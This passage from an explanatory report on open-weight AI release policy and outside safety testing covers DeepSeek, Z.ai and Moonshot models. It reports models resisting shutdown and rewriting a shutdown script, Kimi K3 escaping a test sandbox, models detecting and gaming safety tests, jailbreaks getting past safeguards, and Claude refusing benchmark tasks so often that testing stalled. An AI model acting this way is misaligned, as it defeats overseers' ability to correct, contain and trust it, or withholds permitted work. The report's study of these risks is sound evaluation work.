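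| Red | Unacceptable because the model crosses a red line | Suspend the release and assess the model again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, because developers usually manage its risks with identity checks and filters on a hosted service. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a release channel that lets the developer keep some control. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only hosts and other outsiders can still limit the damage.

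### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out this kind of worst-case assessment before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes the assessment. Tse and colleagues cite the paper as an example of testing for tampering. The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse. They used relevant tasks with access to a web browser for biology, and trained it as an agent on hacking challenges for cybersecurity. They then compared the resulting model with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

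The retrained model performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. It might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because of how good the model was at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. It then widened access and published the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports. Giving access in steps like this is called staged release. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)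 knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying weights.

Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber abilities developed faster than it expected. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from post-training, the stage that follows the main training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments, so the improvement was not entirely accidental. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the relevant safety tests after any material change in training, tools or release channel. GLM-5.3 shows why developers should do this even when the base model is unchanged.

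The delay gave defenders some time to prepare. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws by the day of the announcement, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It also added request filters, monitoring and refusal training, but only the refusal training is part of the weights. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

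Z.ai did not use the MIT licence this time. The new licence requires some large hosting companies to undergo a security review by Z.ai, according to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. This gives Z.ai some influence over businesses that rent out the model, but the company acknowledged at the announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model once it was published. Z.ai also announced at the outset how long it would delay publication. A staged release is a safety check only if a bad result at one stage can stop the next, and setting a publication date in advance makes stopping harder.

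GLM-5.3 would have been difficult to place on DeepSeek's scale. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8 percent. That would make it L3 in cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, it beat every other open-weight model in Z.ai's comparison but trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make it L2. Under DeepSeek's rules, the choice of test could have determined whether the company had to document a safety margin.

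### One model through both procedures

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron and scores its dangerous abilities from 0 to 100. The developer's experts set the red line for published weights at 80 in every area. The numbers are invented to make the steps easier to follow, and neither procedure reduces the decision to a score.

| Risk area | Best open model | Best closed model | Heron without filters | Heron after hostile retraining | DeepSeek level | Framework zone |
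|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 55 | 75 | 62 | 66 | L2 | Yellow |
| Chemical and biological threats | 52 | 70 | 71 | 83 | L3 | Red |
| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 60 | 40 | 44 | L1 | Green |
| Loss of control | 50 | 65 | 50 | 54 | L2 | Yellow |

Under DeepSeek's procedure, the developer must document a sufficient safety margin before publishing Heron's weights, because Heron's biology score of 71 is higher than the best closed model's. The score is nine points below the red line. If the ethics committee finds that margin sufficient and accepts the protections in the other areas, the developer can publish the weights. The developer decides separately whether to open the hosted service. With filters on, Heron might score only 30 in biology, so the hosted service could open even if the committee rejected publishing the weights.

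Under the framework, the developer also retrains Heron as an attacker would. The biology score rises to 83, above the red line, so the developer suspends the release. It could then remove dangerous biology from the training data, train the model again and repeat the tests. If the score after hostile retraining fell to 60, biology would probably move to the yellow zone, allowing a staged release.

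The other ratings depend more on judgement. Heron's cyber abilities are well above those of existing open models, but software companies can fix many flaws if they get access first, so the developer puts cybersecurity in the yellow zone. In a country whose hospitals and utilities rarely update their software, the same score might belong in the red zone. Even the retrained model is slightly weaker at manipulation than one anyone can already download, and the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable. For loss of control, the developer has to rely on the general framework, because Tse and colleagues leave this area out of their list of risks. They see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. If Heron sometimes resists shutdown in tests, the developer treats this as an early warning and rates loss of control yellow.

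The procedures lead to different decisions about Heron because only one includes the hostile retraining. If DeepSeek retrains models this way in its own assessments, the difference disappears.

### How a relative limit rises

DeepSeek and Tse et al. both rely on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. DeepSeek uses it to assign levels, while Tse et al. use it to decide how much testing a release needs. Under their approach, models that exceed the closed frontier need the most testing, models that match it need standard tests, and models well below it need lighter ones.

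If a limit on dangerous ability is set relative to existing models, it rises as those models improve. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 for dangerous ability, and developers agree that a new model may exceed the current best by up to five points. If three developers take turns publishing, each twice a year, the best score could reach 80 within a year without anyone breaking the agreement.

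| Release | Best open model before | New model | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 55 | 60 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 65 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 65 | 70 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 70 | 75 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 75 | 80 | 5 | 30 |

After a year the best open model scores 80, which is the red line in Heron's case. Every developer followed the rule, and none added more than five points. The same rule would have forbidden a single release that went from 50 to 80. Each point also need not add the same amount of danger. If models first provide the missing step in making a weapon at a score of 73, the fifth release does much more harm than the first.

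Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can compound and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Keeping the starting point fixed would be stricter. If the three developers could add no more than 15 points to the original 50, the fourth release would exceed the limit. But someone would have to choose the starting point and the allowance, and competing companies would have to accept both.

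DeepSeek's policy has less of this problem than the simple rule. An L1 model is by definition weaker than the best open model, so it cannot raise the maximum. A model that does raise it is at least L2 and needs a red-line analysis. But the level assigned to a given score still falls over time. If ExploitBench alone determined the level, a model scoring 50 would have counted as L2 before 28 August 2026, when it would have beaten every open-weight model in Z.ai's comparison. Afterwards it would have counted as L1 because it would have trailed GLM-5.3.

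This process is weak once another developer has crossed a red line. Suppose a company with no safety policy publishes a model that scores 85 in one area. If DeepSeek then finishes a model that scores 84, that model is L1 in that area, and DeepSeek can publish it without a red-line analysis.

### Marginal risk and fixed red lines

Supporters of the marginal-risk approach would reply that the second model in this example does little harm. Attackers can already download the stronger one, so withholding the weaker one mainly hurts researchers, small companies and defenders who need to run a model privately. A fixed limit that ignores what is already available could stop useful releases while barely hindering attackers. Comparing two models on the same test is also much easier than estimating how many attacks a model will cause. OpenAI's researchers could show that gpt-oss was roughly level with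 existing open-weight models, but nobody could have told them how much harm to expect from it.

This argument is strongest when attackers can get the alternative, and weaker when a developer compares its model with closed ones. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, so the comparable ability was new to most attackers, even though by that comparison GLM-5.3 added nothing to the frontier. Safeguards on ordinary commercial models are a weaker barrier than restricted access, as the South Korean bank thefts showed, so the marginal risk of an open model depends on how well closed models' safeguards work.

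It is still unclear how much risk the release of GLM-5.3 added. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with such skills would significantly accelerate cyber threats, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on 6 October, more than a month after the release, that no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but five weeks is a short time, investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and the hacker behind the South Korean thefts did use GLM-5.3 alongside other models.

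The case for fixed red lines is that publication is permanent. A company that judges its model against those already available may publish one it would have refused to publish a year earlier, even though the model is just as dangerous, only because competitors have since released similar ones. A second dangerous model can also add harm even if it is slightly weaker than the first, because it may be cheaper to run, work on smaller machines or be easier to retrain. With a fixed line, the developer must at least ask whether the ability is too dangerous to distribute at all.

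Experts disagree about where to draw fixed lines, and a line drawn before hospitals and software companies improve their defences may later be too strict. A company that respects a line also does little to make the world safer if its competitors publish anyway. But this is a reason to get more developers to adopt the same lines, since a purely relative rule would let the least careful developer set the limit for everyone.

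Comparisons are therefore more useful for deciding how closely to examine a model than for deciding whether to publish it. DeepSeek already uses them this way at L2 and L3, where the comparison triggers a separate red-line analysis. A brief version of that analysis at L1 would cover cases where another company has already crossed the red line. It would take little work, because most L1 models would be far below the line. DeepSeek might still publish a model that added almost nothing to what attackers could download, but its ethics committee would know that the model was over the red line.

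## Voluntary commitments and how well they are kept

DeepSeek published its release policy in December 2026, two years after it had joined other Chinese companies in a public pledge on AI safety. Voluntary norms often spread this slowly. A company makes a public pledge, usually alongside its competitors, and later writes a framework with procedures for keeping it. The company then publishes results that show whether it followed those procedures, and outsiders use the results to compare companies. Signing a pledge takes far less work than keeping it, and a company can stop after any of these steps.

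The leading American companies had written frameworks before there was a shared pledge. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in late 2023, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the largest developers set up. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments asked the rest of the industry to promise to do what these two companies had already begun.

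### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Signatories promised to identify red lines for dangerous abilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one. They included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*).

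In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Sixteen of them had not signed the Seoul commitments. The two texts are so similar, with some identical wording, that Singer thinks the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. The table shows Singer's comparison.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
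|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find severe threats) | Included | Included |
| Openness about a model's abilities and limitations | Included | Included |
| Internal structures for keeping models secure | Included | Included |
| Research on risks, and use of AI on global problems | Included | Included |
| Red lines, and steps to take if a model crosses them | The central commitment | Not a focus |
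| Security of data and critical infrastructure | Less extensive | More extensive |
| Open-source releases | No specific clause | A clause on adopting appropriate safety measures |
| Sponsor | British and South Korean governments | A think tank under China's industry ministry, with an industry alliance that the ministry guides |

The Seoul commitments require signatories to decide when a model is too dangerous, but give them no particular guidance on publishing weights. Signatories of the Chinese pledge promise to take care with open-source releases, but do not have to name a level of danger at which they would stop. A company could probably keep every clause of the Chinese pledge and still publish the weights of any model, however capable, as long as it had tested the model and described its limitations.

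Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI. But the Chinese pledge may carry more weight at home than a Western company's promise, because it has close state backing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank behind the pledge, led working groups whose recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs the pledge therefore has reason to expect that parts of it will become binding.

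### Framework 2.0

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have since written the red lines that the Chinese pledge lacked. They published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. The framework has six stages for developers: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the results, reducing the risk and governing the process.

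Tse and colleagues explain that the framework sets specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. It also sets yellow lines, which are early warnings that a developer should strengthen its safety and security measures. These give the developer time to act, because one that tests only against the red line might discover the danger after it has finished the model.

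The laboratory also tests models against its own framework. The February 2026 edition of its technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, adds 17 harder scenarios to PACEbench, the laboratory's test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own. It also introduces a method that pits attackers against defenders to automate the repair of security flaws.

Developers have so far used only parts of the framework. DeepSeek refers to it for categories of red lines, and Z.ai helped write the companion on open weights, which advises the industry but does not set policy for Z.ai's own releases. A LessWrong post, *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, credits the laboratory that wrote the framework with a detailed safety policy but does not count it as a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote frameworks for models they were about to release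 themselves, whereas China's most detailed framework comes from a research institute. Its effect therefore depends on whether the companies that build the strongest models choose to apply it.

If several Chinese developers adopted a shared framework with the same red lines, outsiders could compare them much more easily than they can compare Western companies, which each write their own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies' frameworks differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they require tests and how much room they leave between a test result and a threshold. The planned responses to a dangerous model also vary, with some frameworks including deletion of the weights and others only a pause in development. Two companies can therefore both keep their commitments and still offer very different protection.

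### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition appeared in July, is the most detailed comparison of companies in different countries. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, then graded each company in six domains from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and the final scores average their grades. The table shows the overall result and four of the domains.

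| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D | F |
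| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- | F |

American-owned companies received the four highest grades, but a company's country does not determine its grade. One American, one Chinese and one European company failed, and xAI scored below two of the three Chinese developers. The four companies best known for open weights, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, hold four of the bottom five places. Nine companies are too few to tell whether their low grades reflect their openness, their smaller safety teams or something else.

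Signing the Seoul commitments did not guarantee a good grade from the Future of Life Institute. Two years after Mistral and Z.ai promised to write safety frameworks, the institute was still recommending that each publish a full one. Another signatory, xAI, had published a framework as promised, but the institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model.

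The Chinese companies did best on current harms, which include harmful outputs, privacy and watermarks. Z.ai and Alibaba both finished ahead of Meta in this domain. The institute attributes much of their ratings to Chinese regulation, which already covers some of these issues, rather than to any lead of their own on safety. The Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous abilities.

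The grades have weaknesses as a measure of compliance. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is a policy position rather than a safety practice. Another is whether it engaged with the institute's questionnaire. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not submit answers, and they rank in the bottom four places. Companies with few safety practices to report may be less willing to answer, but a company with good unpublished practices would also lose points by not answering.

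The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026. Framework 2.0, Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, its work with Concordia AI, and DeepSeek's release policy all came later. DeepSeek's F for safety frameworks is based on evidence from before the company had published one, and a grade given today might well be higher.

### SemiAnalysis's count of published tests

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis used a narrower measure that required less judgement. It checked whether nine Chinese companies had published a safety result for each of 857 models they had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It counted only specific results for a named model, on topics such as harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), privacy or dangerous abilities. A general statement that a company had tested its model did not count.

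Researchers found published safety test results for 31 models from Chinese developers, or 3.6 percent of releases, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models, or 1.1 percent, had results available by the day of release. The lower figure matters more for open weights, because people have already made copies by the time a warning is published a month after launch.

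The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 models fall into neither group, presumably because the company's disclosure was too vague to count as a result.

The figure of 3.6 percent could make Chinese practice look worse than it is because it covers all 857 models released by nine companies. That is about 95 models per company, most of which cannot have been frontier models. Frontier safety norms were never meant to cover a small translation model from 2021, so a count limited to each company's strongest models would be more informative. The figure could also make Chinese practice look better than it is, because a toxicity test is enough to qualify. The Indian Express also reports that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous abilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This is better evidence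 of a gap in the norms than the 3.6 percent figure.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major releases, and their index grades for information sharing are much higher. But SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American companies, so its count can't be used to calculate how many times more often these three disclose.

### Tests that companies do not publish

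Both the index and the SemiAnalysis count rely largely on what companies disclose, so they can miss tests that a developer kept private. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* reports an anonymous source's claim that DeepSeek tests for dangerous abilities before each release without mentioning it. The post's author puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind below one in five. The claim and the guess are both weak evidence, and DeepSeek's new policy is better evidence that the company now intends to run such tests.

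Chinese developers do some testing that the public never sees, since they have to run a battery of tests and submit the results to regulators before release. But the overwhelming majority of that effort goes into testing for political and social content, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. These hidden tests therefore probably account for only a small part of the missing evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons.

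CAICT also runs voluntary safety assessments. In 2026 it invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Unlike a company's own report, these assessments involve an outside tester. But a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to register.

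The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends coordinated verification, so that outsiders can check safety commitments, compare them and follow them over time. Its contributors include staff of the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, although the text does not represent their employers' positions. It also assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI and found that most were weaker in verification and accountability than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

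A developer that keeps its test results private can still prevent harm by acting on bad ones. But private results don't help a hospital decide whether to run the model, or a software company learn which attacks have become easier. They also give competitors no reason to believe the developer is taking precautions, which matters because some competitors have made their own precautions depend on what others do.

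### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. In that case, Anthropic would say openly how risky AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate.

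Both clauses apply the marginal-risk argument to protections that a company has already promised. Including them is at least candid, and a company that intends to respond to its competitors does better to set the conditions in advance than to abandon a promise under pressure.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if they approached a red line, and some of them cited conditions that depend on competitors. The institute singles out version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and urges the company to restore its earlier commitment. Its reviewers say the retreat has undermined safety frameworks in general.

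Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in an essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead, since projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. If the lead is the three to seven months that separate the best open-weight models from the best closed ones, this allows a short pause at most. Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down, because fear of China influences people's answers more than any measured gap does.

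Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a joint pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would pause only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None has promised to pause first, and the proposals do not specify what would trigger or end a pause.

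One developer without safeguards can therefore affect more than its own users. Suppose that six companies sell comparable models, and that five of them protect against biological misuse. One of the five will drop its protection once one competitor lacks it, another once two competitors do, and a third once three do. The other two never will. The sixth company's unprotected model leads the first company to drop its protection, which leads the second to do the same, and then the third. Four of the six models end up unprotected, though only one began that way. If the sixth company had protected its model too, all six would have kept their safeguards.

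Real companies would not react so mechanically. The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses allow a change but do not require one, and OpenAI's conditions would slow it. But the company that benefits from relaxing a safeguard also decides whether the conditions apply, and it has to judge a competitor it may know little about. GLM-5.3 is the sort of release these clauses were written for, since it came close to the best closed models at hacking and Anthropic's testers easily got past its safeguards.

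American companies can hardly distinguish a Chinese developer that tests carefully but publishes nothing from one that does not test at all, and they could cite either as a reason to relax their own protections. If DeepSeek's future model cards explain its release decisions in enough detail for others to check, American companies will find it harder to cite DeepSeek as that reason.

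## Testing models without the developer's cooperation

Once a company such as DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, a government laboratory, a university or a competitor can download the model and test it without asking the company or waiting for its model card. DeepSeek gives outside testing as one of its reasons for publishing weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*. When a foreign developer discloses little and no court can compel it to disclose more, such tests may be the only independent evidence of what its models can do.

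### What the weights add and what they leave hidden

Evaluators can test closed models too by using the developer's service like any other customer. But the developer then sees the questions, can block the account and can change the model at any time. It may also filter requests and answers, in which case the evaluator is measuring the model and its filters together.

An evaluator with the weights has a fixed copy, so other teams can repeat its tests on the same files. It can run the model without filters, and it can keep its questions private, as a government would need to do for classified tests. It can also retrain the model to find out what an attacker could get from it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

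The weights reveal little about how the developer made the model. For Kimi K3, NVIDIA lists the size of the training data and the methods of collecting and labelling it as undisclosed. An evaluator who doesn't know what a model was trained on can't easily tell whether it solved a problem or reproduced a memorized answer. When the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws in open-source code, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs the firm examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

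Outside evaluators also can't test unreleased models unless a law gives them access, as EU law can. If DeepSeek uses its new policy to keep a dangerous model on its own servers, that would reduce the risk from downloads, but outsiders could test the model only through the API, if at all.

Another limit is that outside tests usually come too late to stop a release. Moonshot left a short gap with Kimi K3, opening its hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promising the weights by 27 July.

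### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested Chinese models since 2025. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with leading American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security, cites the finding that AI agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

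Those models are now several generations old. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a fuller account of its methods. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. To check its set-up, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It then combined results from many tests with item response theory, a method designed for human exams. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

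pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger would solve that same task about 91 percent of the time. The method allows comparisons between models that did not all take the same tests. But a single number can hide an unusual strength, so CAISI calculated cyber ability separately.

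CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
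| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 scored about as well as the American models on GPQA, a well-known public test, but only a little over half as high as the best of them on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private. Familiarity with the public questions could explain some of the difference, though all four models score so high on GPQA that it barely distinguishes them.

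CAISI also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, where it had to build a working attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI had the model's weights but did not use them to remove its trained refusals. Its results therefore show only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts, and an attacker who modified the model could do more.

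### SaferAI's comparison with Claude

The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. The type of request probably explains the difference, since CAISI's 30 requests stated a harmful purpose, while many cyber and biology tasks look like ordinary technical work.

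Claude's refusals also left SaferAI without a complete baseline. CAISI avoided this problem by using versions of the American models with their outer filters switched off. Ordinary customers cannot get these versions, so CAISI presumably needed help from Anthropic and OpenAI, even though it needed none from Z.ai.

The Next Web does not specify whether SaferAI ran the weights itself or used Z.ai's service. If it used the service, any filters Z.ai applied also failed to stop the requests. If it ran the weights itself, the result applies only to copies without those filters.

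### Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, a week after Kimi K3's launch and before its weights were due for release, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench and the 32-step simulated network attack on which AISI had earlier tested GLM-5.2. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the American models' average on ExploitBench.

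| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Average progress in the network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

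The averages understate the danger from an attacker who can try repeatedly. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the strongest closed models. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. However, ten attempts are too few to establish that rate, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

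UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests the agencies could run, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone. Testing through Moonshot's service gave them an early result, but a narrower one than CAISI had obtained with GLM-5.2's weights.

Some reports connect AISI with another test, in which Kimi K3 left its test environment. Frontier Security, an American research firm, announced the incident in early August. The firm had used AISI's sandbox software, which is meant to isolate a model during a test. According to RANE's *China Moonshot AI Escapes Sandbox During Testing* (2026), the model exploited a mistake in the network settings. AISI and CAISI reported no escape in their own evaluation.

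The incident is evidence about the sandbox as much as about Kimi K3. Frontier Security warned that other models with strong reasoning could probably find the same shortcut, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*. An evaluator who runs a downloaded model is responsible for containing it. If containment fails, the model may affect outside systems or find information that makes its test scores meaningless.

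### Shutdown tests of two DeepSeek models

Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro is only partly an example of testing without the developer's cooperation, because DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it. According to its report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not change the findings.

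The assessment most likely appeared on Wednesday, 25 November 2026, the date given in both *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) and *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026). Concordia's web page followed on 26 November. *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (dnoticias.pt, 2026) instead puts publication at the weekend, probably because the South China Morning Post reported the findings that Saturday.

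Concordia gave the model tasks in a simulated workplace containing a script that would shut it down. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, had run similar tests in October on a smaller DeepSeek model, without money or special access from DeepSeek. Readers could easily confuse the two studies because their headline figures are so close.

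| | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4 Pro, version of 13 August | V4.1 Flash, version of 17 October |
| Paid for by DeepSeek | Yes | No |
| Higher rate of interference with shutdown | 40%, without filters | 39%, after a warning of shutdown |
| Lower rate | 12%, with filters | 2%, when told to allow shutdown |

Fangcun's rate fell from 39 to 2 percent after a single added instruction, so neither headline figure is a fixed property of the model. Concordia's 40 percent is the share of relevant test cases in which V4 Pro resisted shutdown, and Concordia designed all of those cases to give the model an opportunity to resist. The figure therefore doesn't mean that V4 Pro would resist four in ten shutdowns in ordinary use.

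The models also often seemed to detect that they were being tested. According to Faisal, 80 percent of the runs without filters in Concordia's test contained signs of this. A model that detects a test might behave better than it would in real use, or might treat the situation as fiction. South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, so behavioural tests are becoming harder to interpret.

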